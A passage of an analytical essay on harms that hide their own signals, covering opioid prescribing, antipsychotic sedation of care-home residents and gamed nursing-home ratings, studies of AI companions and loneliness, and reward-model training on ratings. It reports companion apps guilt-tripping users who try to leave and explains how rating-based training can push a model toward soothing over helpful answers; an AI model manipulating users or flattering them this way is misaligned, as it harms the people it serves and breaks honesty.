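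A national total can also obscure local increases. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, reports that deaths rose in 430 counties in the year to March 2026 while the national figure fell. A federal shutdown also stopped updates to the monthly count between September 2025 and January 2026, according to Filter's *Delayed CDC Data Show the Drop in Overdose Deaths Has Slowed Down*.

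The more basic problem is that a death count shows a harm only after it has killed people. Laboratories that test street drugs can give an earlier warning. One in Pennsylvania identified 27 new drugs in 2025 and another 23 in less than five months of 2026, including an opioid that may be up to ten times as strong as fentanyl. Its staff can find such a drug before it spreads widely, even if users don't feel that anything is wrong.

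### When the relief stopped

Falling prescription counts were a misleading measure of success against opioids. Progreso Hispano News' *Muertes por opioides registran su nivel más bajo en casi una década* (2026) reports a federal analysis of pharmacy records, which found that the number of opioid prescriptions in March 2026 was 45.3% of its March 2015 level. The total dose was 35.2% of its March 2015 level, so the average prescription was also about 22% smaller. Anyone who judged the response by prescriptions would have seen progress during years when fentanyl was pushing deaths to a record.

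Some of the reduction was clearly good, since SPACE and OPAL suggest that many patients gained nothing from these drugs. But taking the drugs away from someone whose body has adapted to them can still be dangerous. In 2016 the CDC advised doctors to be cautious about high doses, and some insurers, pharmacies and states turned the advice into fixed limits. Doctors cut some patients' doses sharply or stopped seeing them. In 2019 the FDA warned that sudden withdrawal had led to uncontrolled pain, severe distress and suicide, and in 2022 the CDC revised its advice to discourage rigid limits.

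It is hard to say how many people this harmed, because patients whose doctors cut their doses often had other problems, such as signs of addiction, that also raise the risk of overdose and suicide. A randomized trial could help separate these effects, but withdrawing opioids abruptly from half of its patients would be unethical.

These patients' experience supports the detection objection more than the rest of the epidemic does. They knew at once that they were worse off, even though official figures were improving, and their complaints helped to change the advice. But the change took years, partly because doctors had learned to suspect anyone who asked for more opioids. Patients in severe pain and patients who were addicted could describe their need in much the same words, and some patients were both in pain and addicted.

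## Sedation of care-home residents

Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to say what hurts, and may shout, pace, hit out or refuse a wash instead. Doctors call this behaviour agitation. Care homes often respond with antipsychotics, which were developed for illnesses such as schizophrenia and can also make people drowsy. A resident with dementia often has no say in this, whereas bereaved people who take a sedative usually choose it for themselves.

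### What agitation can mean

*Efficacy of therapeutic intervention with NanoBEO to manage agitation and pain* (Scuteri, Pagliaro and colleagues, 2024) describes agitation as a way of seeking help with discomfort, such as pain. Pain affects 30% to 80% of nursing-home residents with dementia, according to *Testing the Implementation of the PAIN-CPG-EIT* (Resnick, Galik and colleagues, 2026), and often nobody assesses it or looks for the cause. Agitation can also come from an infection, from fear, or from the dementia itself, as when a resident mistakes the night nurse for a burglar.

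*Nursing Homes’ Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026), by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, draws on 40 government inspections for examples of what can happen when staff don't look for the cause of a resident's behaviour. At one home, a man with dementia seemed a little more agitated than usual, so his doctor raised his dose of antipsychotic. He turned out to have pneumonia. He came back from hospital much better, and was singing, but nobody reviewed the higher dose.

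Other residents were objecting to their care. One woman made a noise at night when staff were slow to answer her call light, and the home gave her an antipsychotic for yelling. Another hated being sprayed by the shower nozzle and was much calmer when staff poured water from a cup. The home gave her an antipsychotic too, and nobody added pouring from a cup to her care plan.

An evening visitor to a quiet home couldn't tell from the quiet whether the staff had answered every call light and treated every sore hip, or had sedated everyone who made a noise. Sedation is less work. A director of nursing told inspectors that medication was "fastest and easiest", and a psychiatrist said that one resident would do fine without his injections, but that the staff didn't have the manpower to deal with his behaviour.

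### Treating pain instead

If pain causes some agitation, treating the pain should reduce it. Husebo, Ballard and colleagues (2011), in *Efficacy of treating pain to reduce behavioural disturbances*, tested this with 352 residents of 18 Norwegian nursing homes who had moderate to severe dementia and serious behavioural problems. They randomly assigned 60 units within the homes to either usual care or eight weeks of stepwise pain treatment. Residents in the treatment group received paracetamol, morphine, a buprenorphine patch or pregabalin, depending on what they were already taking.

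Agitation scores fell by an average of 17% with pain treatment. The difference from usual care was about 7 points (95% confidence interval, 3.7 to 10.3) on a scale where residents needed at least 39 points to enter the trial.

The Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental health research, advises caution because the trial lacked proper blinding. Staff who knew a resident was getting painkillers may have rated her as calmer because they expected her to be. Morphine and pregabalin can cause drowsiness, so some of the calm could have been sedation, though paracetamol would not have this effect. The trial also left out people whose main problem was severe aggression, as *The Interactive Relationship between Pain, Psychosis, and Agitation in People with Dementia* explains, so it provides little evidence about the residents staff find hardest to manage.

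According to Bonifer in *Schmerztherapie bei Demenz*, the palliative care doctor Claud Regnard objected that painkillers should come at the end of the search for causes of agitation, not the beginning. He has a point, because paracetamol could mask a woman's undiagnosed broken hip. But it would at least reduce her pain. An antipsychotic might leave her in just as much pain and only stop her from showing it.

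### Effects on survival

In April 2005 the FDA warned that newer antipsychotics raise the risk of death in elderly people with dementia. The FDA's *Deaths with Antipsychotics in Elderly Patients with Behavioral Disturbances* describes 17 placebo-controlled trials with 5,106 patients. Deaths were 1.6 to 1.7 times as common on the drugs, and 15 of the 17 trials showed more deaths in the drug group. According to the warning now on the drugs' labels, the death rate in a typical ten-week trial was about 4.5%, compared with 2.6% on placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 50 people treated.

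Most of the deaths came from heart problems or infections, mainly pneumonia. Pharmaceutical Executive reports a researcher's speculation that sedated patients spend long periods lying down, which can lead to pneumonia and blood clots. Masking could also contribute, if a drowsy resident with early pneumonia complains less and staff notice the illness later. Death counts can't separate these explanations. If masking does contribute, regular checks of temperature and breathing should prevent some of the deaths, even in residents who stay on the drug.

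The trials behind the warning were short. The DART-AD trial lasted longer and approached the question from the other side, by taking the drugs away. It enrolled 165 people with Alzheimer's disease in British care homes who had been on an antipsychotic for at least three months, and randomly assigned them to continue for a year or switch to a placebo. *The dementia antipsychotic withdrawal trial (DART-AD)* gives these survival rates for the 128 people who started their assigned treatment:

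| Time since the start | Continued the drug | Switched to placebo |
|---|---:|---:|
| 12 months | 70% | 77% |
| 24 months | 46% | 71% |
| 36 months | 30% | 59% |

Over the whole follow-up, people on placebo died at a rate 42% lower than people on antipsychotics, with a confidence interval of 5% to 65%. The difference at 12 months could easily have been due to chance, and the large differences appeared only after the year of assigned treatment had ended. The trial therefore supports the FDA's warning but does not reliably estimate the long-term risk. An English observational study that followed care-home residents, *Carer coping and resident agitation as predictors of quality of life*, found no link between antipsychotics and survival. However, its confidence interval allowed for a death rate a third higher among users, and it would have missed residents who died soon after starting a drug,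 before they could be enrolled.

DART-AD also compared the behaviour of residents who stopped taking the drugs with that of residents who continued. In *A randomised, blinded, placebo-controlled trial in dementia patients continuing or stopping neuroleptics*, Ballard, Lana and colleagues found no clear difference after six months in either mental function or symptoms such as agitation. The drugs were apparently no longer doing much to calm most of these residents. The likely exceptions were those who began with more severe symptoms, since there was some evidence that they did better if they stayed on the drugs.

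### When sedation is humane

Some residents are dangerous. KFF Health News' *They Resisted Giving Their Mom Sedating Drugs* describes an 85-year-old woman in a Michigan dementia unit who, according to the unit, had started hitting or kicking the aides who changed and bathed her. The unit insisted on sedatives to protect its residents and workers, but her sons refused because of the FDA's warning. The unit sent her to the emergency room eight times in five weeks and finally wouldn't take her back. The family called this retaliation, which the unit denies, and part of their lawsuit is due to go to trial in 2027. Even if the family is right, aides need some protection from residents who kick them.

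*The Use of Antipsychotic Drugs for Treating Behavioral Symptoms in Alzheimer's Disease* cites pooled results in which the antipsychotic risperidone reduced aggression more than placebo did, and notes that the UK has approved it for short-term use in dementia. Doctors are supposed to try care without drugs first, but *Pharmacotherapy of Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms of Dementia* reports that it is often of limited use for agitation.

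Another resident may believe every night that strangers have come to kill him, and nobody can persuade him otherwise. His fear doesn't reflect any real danger, so there is nothing for staff to find and fix, and a drug that eases it for a few weeks helps him. The American Psychiatric Association accepts antipsychotics in dementia for cases like this, where symptoms are severe, dangerous or very distressing to the patient. It advises the lowest dose for a short time, after other approaches have failed. Psychiatric Times reports that the DART-AD investigators likewise thought their results did not weaken the case for short-term treatment of severe symptoms.

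Short-term treatment can easily become permanent. If the man is calm, staff may conclude that the drug is working, and if he isn't, that he needs more. HHS OIG describes a resident who stayed on the same dose for about a year and a half despite five recommendations from a pharmacist to reduce it. The only way to find out whether the man still needs the drug is to lower the dose and watch him, which takes staff time and may mean some bad nights for them.

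### Publishing each home's rate

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that regulates American nursing homes, began a campaign against unnecessary antipsychotics in 2012. The agency publishes the share of each home's residents who receive them. Since 2015, that share has counted towards the home's star rating, which families use to choose a home. Nationally, the share of long-stay residents on an antipsychotic fell from 23.9% in late 2011 to 14.2% in the second quarter of 2025, according to CMS's *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes*.

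The figure leaves out residents with schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome. This is reasonable because a person with schizophrenia may well need the drug, but it also lets a home improve its rating by changing a diagnosis. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026) describes one home where staff systematically added schizophrenia, which rarely begins in old age, to residents' records. As they did, the home's reported rate fell from more than 80% to 5% within a few years. Company officials told staff at two homes to use a "schizophrenia umbrella" of more than 200 conditions, including epilepsy and coma.

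The published rate can't distinguish a false diagnosis from a real improvement. Take a home with 100 long-stay residents, none of whom has an exempt condition:

| | At first | Ten residents stop the drug | Twelve residents get a false diagnosis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Residents on the drug | 24 | 14 | 24 |
| Residents who count towards the rate | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Those who count and are on the drug | 24 | 14 | 12 |
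| Published rate | 24% | 14% | 14% |

The false diagnoses also undermined other checks. A pharmacist reviews every resident's drugs each month and should question an antipsychotic prescribed without a diagnosis to justify it. Several medical directors admitted adding a schizophrenia diagnosis to satisfy the pharmacist or to avoid trouble with inspectors. Some clinicians then attributed symptoms to schizophrenia that may have come from an infection.

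Nobody knows how common this was. HHS OIG chose its 40 inspections partly because they had found misuse of antipsychotics, so the homes inspected don't represent the country's homes. A study by Theresa Shireman, discussed in Michigan Medicine's podcast *Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes*, found no increase in new exempting diagnoses among residents with dementia after either the 2012 campaign or the 2015 change to the star ratings. By the table's arithmetic, false diagnoses could explain the whole national fall only if homes had given them to about 11% of long-stay residents. That would be fraud on an enormous scale, so a good part of the fall is probably real.

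Some of it may reflect missing reports. HHS OIG's *CMS Could Improve the Data It Uses to Monitor Antipsychotic Drugs* found that in 2018, 12,091 older long-stay residents, 5% of those whose claims it checked, had an insurance claim for an antipsychotic that their home had not reported. Some of these gaps were probably not reporting errors, because homes report only the drugs a resident has taken in the previous seven days.

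The rate also covers only antipsychotics, but other drugs can sedate people. The doctors who write the GeriPal blog complain that colleagues still prescribe mood stabilisers such as valproic acid for agitation, despite their side effects and the lack of evidence that they work. The inspector general reported in 2022 that the use of anticonvulsants, which include valproic acid, had risen in nursing homes while antipsychotic use fell. This fits the suspicion that some homes switched drugs but doesn't prove it, because doctors also prescribe anticonvulsants for epilepsy and nerve pain.

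Since January 2026, CMS has made the rate harder to manipulate by adding insurance claims to the homes' own reports and using them to check exempting diagnoses. WHCA's *CMS Updates Long Stay Antipsychotic Measure Calculation* reports that the new method wrongly counted some residents with a real history of schizophrenia, an error CMS planned to correct in April. The 14.2% figure comes from the old method, so a higher national rate under the new one wouldn't necessarily mean that homes were sedating more people.

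Project PAUSE (2024), a coalition that wants CMS to drop the measure from the star ratings, objects that the measure counts appropriate prescriptions along with inappropriate ones. This is a fair complaint for homes that take in the most disturbed patients. In March 2026, The Spokesman-Review's *Nursing homes falsely label patients schizophrenic to sedate them, OIG says* reported that CMS was considering letting homes exclude from the count any use they could show to be appropriate. Such a rule would be fairer to good homes, but like the schizophrenia exemption, it would give bad homes a reason to make inappropriate use look justified on paper.

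### Who gains from the quiet

Sedating care-home residents gives the staff a quieter home, but the residents bear the risk. With a toothache, the man who takes the painkillers gets both the relief and, if he ignores the decay, the abscess. One psychiatrist told an inspector that the drugs were more for the benefit of the staff. A Pennsylvania home gave an antipsychotic to a woman over 100 who was happily looking after baby dolls and had no distress to relieve.

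This changes the smoke detector rule, p > C / H. Suppose a home pays the full cost, C, of examining an agitated resident but bears only a share k of the harm, H, if she is ill, through its conscience, its reputation or the risk of a lawsuit. A home that weighed only its own costs would examine her when

p > C / (kH)

If an examination costs 50 and prevents harm worth 5,000, staff should examine a resident whenever the chance of illness is above 1%. With k at one-tenth, the home examines her only when the chance is above 10%. It would therefore sedate a resident with a 5% chance of pneumonia without examining her, and doing so would serve its own interests. Publishing the rates was an attempt to make homes bear more of the consequences of sedation, but some changed residents' diagnoses instead.

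The detection objection relies on people who suffer being able to do something about it or tell someone who will. A sedated resident can do neither, so she depends on relatives and inspectors. Relatives often did not know that a resident had been diagnosed with schizophrenia. Several families told inspectors so, and a court-appointed guardian learned of one such diagnosis shortly before she had to report to the court. When CMS began auditing these diagnoses in 2023, officials said they had no plans to notify the relatives of residents with false ones, according to Fortune (2023).

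In its reply to the inspector general, CMS pointed out that its own inspections had uncovered every one of these cases. But it has since shortened inspections for homes it rates highly. Skilled Nursing News' *Lawmakers Sound Alarm on CMS’ New Risk-Based Survey* (2026) reports that in a qualifying home with up to 174 residents, two inspectors now do the work of four and start with a sample of six residents. If a home of 120 were sedating five people without good reason, a random sample of six would include none of them about 77% of the time. Inspectors can choose whom to look at, which should improve their chances of finding such a case, unless they choose residents who seem to be having trouble, because sedation can hide the signs of it.

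## Experiments on AI companions and loneliness

People who talk to a chatbot for company usually choose to, unlike care-home residents given sedatives, who rarely have a choice. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that 33% of a representative sample of UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 4% did so every day. Most of them used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT.

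If a chatbot mutes loneliness, its users should feel less lonely but see other people only as often as before, or less often. If it helps them make friends, for example by giving a shy person practice, they should feel less lonely and see more people. If it takes up time they would have spent with friends and gives them little in return, they should see fewer people and feel lonelier. A study has to measure contact as well as loneliness to tell these outcomes apart. Even then, less loneliness without more contact doesn't prove muting, since a housebound man who has no more visitors than before may feel less lonely because the chatbot gave him the conversation he lacked.

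### Relief after fifteen minutes

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) paid people online to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways, and asked them before and after how lonely they felt. One group talked to a chatbot that posed as a human, and the researchers analysed only the people from that group who believed it was human.

| How people spent the 15 minutes | People analysed | Average loneliness before | Average loneliness after |
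|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. Watching YouTube had no clear effect, and people who sat alone with their thoughts became lonelier. The groups were too small to show that a chatbot and a person are equally good, just as the small morphine trials could not show that morphine does not impair diagnosis. The other person was also a stranger typing in a chat window, which is very different from spending an evening with a friend.

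The table covers only 227 of the 601 people the researchers recruited. They excluded about half for failing comprehension checks, mostly because of one confusing question, but the results held when they included them.

In a further experiment, a chatbot reduced people's loneliness throughout a week of daily conversations. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) says that the benefit did not build up from one session to the next and calls it "acute rather than durable relief". Such a chatbot resembles a painkiller that the patient has to keep taking.

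These experiments provide little evidence about how AI companions affect human contact. Fifteen minutes is too short to change anyone's social life, and the researchers told participants not to socialise with anyone else during that time.

### Slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured both loneliness and contact with other people. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

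On average, participants' loneliness and their socialising with other people both fell very slightly over the month, with a coefficient of −0.02 in each case. We would expect this pattern if chatbots muted loneliness. But everyone in the study used a chatbot, so we don't know how a similar group without one would have changed. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could explain both results.

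People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. Average use was about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Fang and colleagues assigned each person a type of chatbot but let them decide how long to use it. A woman whose friends were drifting away that month might well have talked to it more and ended up lonelier, even if the chatbot had no effect on her.

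The same problem affects the comparison between voice and text. Voice users were slightly less lonely than text users after the researchers adjusted for time spent, but using voice led people to talk for longer. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can introduce a bias that random assignment would otherwise prevent.

ChatGPT may also have encouraged these people to see others. An automated classifier judged that about 15% of its text messages suggested a social activity, and 23% reminded the user of the value of human connection. Companion apps may instead discourage people from seeing others. De Freitas cites an audit of five large companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave, such as making them feel guilty for neglecting the companion. The results with ChatGPT may make companion apps look better than they are.

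### Chatbots compared with word games and strangers

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not clearly differ in loneliness or social health. The researchers measured social health with questions about belonging and how people felt about the things they did with others.

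The Replika users did report a stronger wish for company and support. After a week they averaged 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.46 for the Wordle players. The difference was similar after two weeks but had disappeared by the end of the third. If Replika had been muting loneliness, this wish should have weakened. Perhaps talking about their lives reminded the Replika users of what they lacked, or Wordle distracted the other group from it.

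The trial could have missed a modest benefit. With about 78 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations, which is fairly large for ten minutes of chat a day. The researchers also didn't select people for being lonely, so some participants had little loneliness to relieve.

Users who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends. Yet their scores for social health changed no more than other users' did. Asking users only whether their chatbot was good for their social life could therefore overstate the benefit.

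In a longer experiment, Li, Folk and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text another first-year student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks (*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, 2026). According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

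This is consistent with the short experiments because the measures differ. Li told 404 Media that people feel better if researchers ask them right after they talk to a chatbot. The relief may have worn off by the time her team asked at the end of the two weeks.

De Freitas objects that the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The meeting could explain why a human partner did better than the chatbot, but not why the chatbot did no better than a one-sentence journal entry. Forgetting might explain that, so the study is weaker evidence about companions with good memories. The students also resemble Bloom's newcomer to a city, for whom loneliness is most useful, because they were surrounded by people they could befriend, and texting one of them was a first step toward friendship.

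De Freitas describes a longer trial with a more hopeful result. Over six weeks, students who received a companion app designed to improve well-being became less lonely than students who received nothing. They also felt more connected to their university, which looks more like help than muting. But because the control group received nothing, the trial can't separate the app's effect from the effect of getting attention from researchers or expecting to feel better. Students could also feel more connected to their university without spending more time with people there.

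### Warmer and colder chatbots

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a chatbot does more good if it tries harder to form a relationship. They asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about personal and emotional topics and others about British politics.

The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. Adding the vector made the model friendlier, so that it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers tested five strengths from −1 to +1, where 0 left the model unchanged. They estimated that a typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28 on this scale.

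At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the colder versions more engaging. A moderately friendly model, at about 0.5, was the most popular, while the friendliest one put some people off.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who talked to relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month with every version, though mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Some were probably just being polite, but the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high in a separate group who had talked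 to the AI only once.

The researchers used sadness at parting to measure wanting, and ratings of the conversations to measure liking. For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, as can happen with an addictive drug. Talking to a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot instead of a colder one produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people. These people may still notice that they enjoy the conversations less than they used to, so their attachment does not necessarily hide the problem.

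The researchers detected no improvement in people's health from this warmth. After a month, people with relationship-seeking versions had almost exactly the same emotional health as people with colder ones. Their social health score was 0.04 standard deviations higher (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10), so any benefit was small. The relationship-seeking versions did improve people's mood straight after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month.

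The social health score can't show whether the chatbot muted loneliness, because it combined answers about loneliness with answers about social ties. Suppose a friendlier chatbot made people 0.2 standard deviations less lonely but also weakened their social ties by the same amount. If the two parts counted equally, the combined score would not change, just as if the chatbot had had no effect. Separate results for the two questionnaires would distinguish these cases.

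Everyone in the four-week trial talked to some version of the AI, so its random assignment can show the effect of the AI's warmth but not of talking to a chatbot at all. Kirk and colleagues also compared these people with 1,506 others who had only one conversation, at the start of the month. People who spent the month on emotional topics ended it with about the same emotional health as the single-conversation group, while those who discussed politics did slightly better. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to these two groups, so other differences between the groups could explain these results.

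### Two weeks without AI

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

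Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. That would move an average participant from the 50th to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. People in the two-week group also had more in-person interactions and reported more social support. They spent more time socialising than the one-day group, and the gap widened over the fortnight. Their working time, mood and general well-being did not clearly change.

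About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3% of the topics in their conversations involved relationships or personal reflection, though about 80% had used AI for social purposes at some point. Some said that without ChatGPT they had asked their family for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. A man who stops calling his mother to ask how long to roast a chicken also loses the rest of the conversation, so an assistant may reduce contact between people even when they use it mainly for practical tasks.

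If this explanation is right, AI had left these people with less company and more loneliness. This is the opposite of muting, because their loneliness still reflected their circumstances and eased when they saw more people.

There are several reasons to doubt the result. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have agreed to give up AI for two weeks may expect to become more sociable. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, against 74% of the one-day group, possibly because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only about $6. Zhao and colleagues also changed their main statistical analysis from the one they had registered in advance, though they report that an analysis closer to the original plan, with a correction for the uneven dropout, gave similar estimates.

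The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks later, after people were free to use AI again. They also said they were using it less, so perhaps they had kept up some of the habits they formed without it. But fewer people answered this later survey, so dropout could have affected its results more.

An effect this size would be hard for any one person to notice. In the two-week group, 42% of the comments about social life described little or no change. People can miss a decline because it is small and gradual, even when nothing has dulled the feeling. Surveys of large groups would be more likely to detect it.

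### Following users for a year

Most trials of chatbots last a month or less, so the evidence on longer use comes from surveys. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia for a year. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they tended to become lonelier afterwards, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not clearly predict a later change, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

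That last finding is an example of reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. Repeated surveys help show which change came first, but they can't rule out a cause the researchers didn't measure. Suppose a man's marriage ends in March. He starts talking to a chatbot in April, and by June the friends he shared with his wife have stopped calling. His chatbot use rose before his loneliness reached its worst, but the divorce could explain both.

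In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says loneliness and chatbot use could feed each other, with lonely people turning to chatbots that then make them lonelier. Folk advised against calling this a spiral when he spoke to 404 Media, because other changes in people's lives could be increasing both loneliness and chatbot use.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play characters, friends or romantic partners. About a year later, 439 of them answered again. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start usually still did, and were more likely by then to use them for companionship. Those who remained heavily engaged reported lower well-being and spent less time with others in person.

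Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced contact mainly explains the link with well-being. They estimate this part by multiplying two associations, both in standard deviations. For intensity of use, the calculation is roughly

(−0.17) × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

where −0.17 is the link between intensive use and time spent with people, and 0.14 is the link between that time and well-being. The remaining link between intensive use and well-being was −0.06. It was not statistically significant, which is why the paper gives it little weight, but it is about three times as large as the part that runs through contact. Taken at face value, these numbers suggest that contact explains only about a quarter of the association.

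The order of events is also unclear. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, when they also measured current chatbot use and well-being. Someone who became depressed during the year might have stopped going out, talked to characters in the evenings instead and scored lower on well-being, without the chatbot causing any of it. Only 37% of the original group returned. People with lower well-being at the start were more likely to return, while the most intensive users were less likely to. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could measure.

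*AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes an earlier study from the same Stanford laboratory, in which people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. This suggests that they may be the users most at risk. But they are also the people most likely to have been struggling before they opened the app, so the companions may not have caused their lower well-being.

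Even a close bond with an AI doesn't seem to remove loneliness. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) divided 467 people who talked to AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who felt intimately attached to it. The more attached groups felt much more cared for and connected through the AI, but the groups differed only slightly in general loneliness. This was a single survey, however, so it could miss a real benefit if lonely people formed the closest bonds and then became somewhat less lonely as a result.

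### Why this isn't successful muting

Only some of these studies measured contact in a way that can test for muting:

| Study | What it compared | Loneliness | Contact with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes with a chatbot, a person, YouTube or nothing | Fell straight after talking to a chatbot | Not tested |
| Fang and colleagues | Chatbot users before and after a month | Fell slightly | Fell slightly |
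| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika and word games | No clear difference | No separate count |
| Li and colleagues | A chatbot, a human peer and a journal | Fell only with the human peer | Part of the treatment for one group |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmer and colder chatbots | Combined with social ties, no clear difference | Combined with loneliness |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks and one day without AI | Lower after two weeks without AI | Higher during two weeks without AI |
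| Folk and Dunn | The same people over a year | Rose after more chatbot use, on one question | Measured as a feeling of connection |
| Zhang and colleagues | Character.AI users a year apart | Part of a well-being score | Lower among more engaged users |

Fang and colleagues' result is the only one in the table that directly fits muting, and their study had no comparison group. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in *Psychology & Marketing* that also fits. Companions improved users' mental health but might damage their offline relationships, particularly when the companions appeared through augmented reality. A randomised trial that counted people's meetings with friends would be a good test of this.

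The other longer studies mostly suggest that chatbots give no lasting relief, or that people become lonelier as they use them more. If AI companions do reduce human contact, this is a different failure from muting, because a person who sees fewer friends and feels lonelier can still feel the loss. This supports the detection objection, because a society of such people would report rising loneliness in surveys and have a reason to look for the cause.

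She might still respond to the feeling in a way that doesn't help. Suppose she feels lonely at eight every evening, talks to a chatbot for twenty minutes and feels better. She might have rung a friend at eight, but by half past she no longer wants to. The next day she is lonely again, and if she fills in a survey about her month, she truthfully reports that she was often lonely. The chatbot muted her loneliness only briefly, but it did so when she was most likely to act on it.

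A monthly questionnaire would miss this kind of muting. Researchers could detect it by asking people several times a day whether they had felt lonely and what they did in the following hour, on days with and without the chatbot. If people contacted friends less often after a lonely moment when the chatbot was available, brief relief would be causing some of the harm Bloom fears. Zhao and colleagues' daily surveys came closest to this, but they counted people's interactions over the day without linking them to lonely moments.

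The benefits are clearest for people who want to feel better for an evening, and possibly for students given an app designed to improve their well-being. In Kirk's trial, 14% of participants came to like the chatbot more without becoming sadder when conversations ended, as one might hope with a hobby. Very lonely people could also benefit more than the average participant, since most of the trials recruited ordinary adults who talked to the chatbot for only a few minutes a day.

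Better chatbots could change these results. De Freitas and colleagues' 15-minute experiment used a model from the GPT-3 family, Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Kirk and colleagues used an open model much smaller than the leading ones. A companion that remembers years of conversation might relieve loneliness for longer, and so be better able to mute it. But just making a companion friendlier probably won't be enough, since the friendliest version in Kirk and colleagues' trial was less appealing than a moderately friendly one.

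None of these trials tested Bloom's most sympathetic case, the old woman with dementia whose family never visits. Researchers could offer a chatbot to residents in some care homes and not others, then record how residents seem to feel and how often relatives visit or ring. They should also ask staff how much time they spend talking to residents, since a calmer resident may get less attention.

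## AI systems trained on reported satisfaction

In most of the trials of AI companions, participants' feedback did not change how the chatbot behaved. Outside such trials, developers use people's ratings to train their models. If people give higher ratings to a chatbot that soothes them than to one that helps them, training on those ratings will make later versions more soothing, even if nobody intends it.

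### How ratings train a model

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then adjusts it to give better replies. Commonly, the developer shows people two replies to the same message and asks which they prefer. It uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a score. The usual formula turns a difference in scores into a predicted choice:

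chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer A is about 73%.

In the next step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes replies to many messages, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot to write high-scoring replies more often. Christiano was first author on a 2017 paper that helped establish this method. He later warned that machine learning would optimize for measurable proxies.

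Suppose a man tells an AI system that his tooth has hurt for a week. One possible reply urges him to see a dentist, and another assures him that such pain usually passes. A rater who knows about teeth will prefer the first. But if enough raters prefer reassurance, the reward model will score reassuring replies higher, and the data will not include the state of the tooth.

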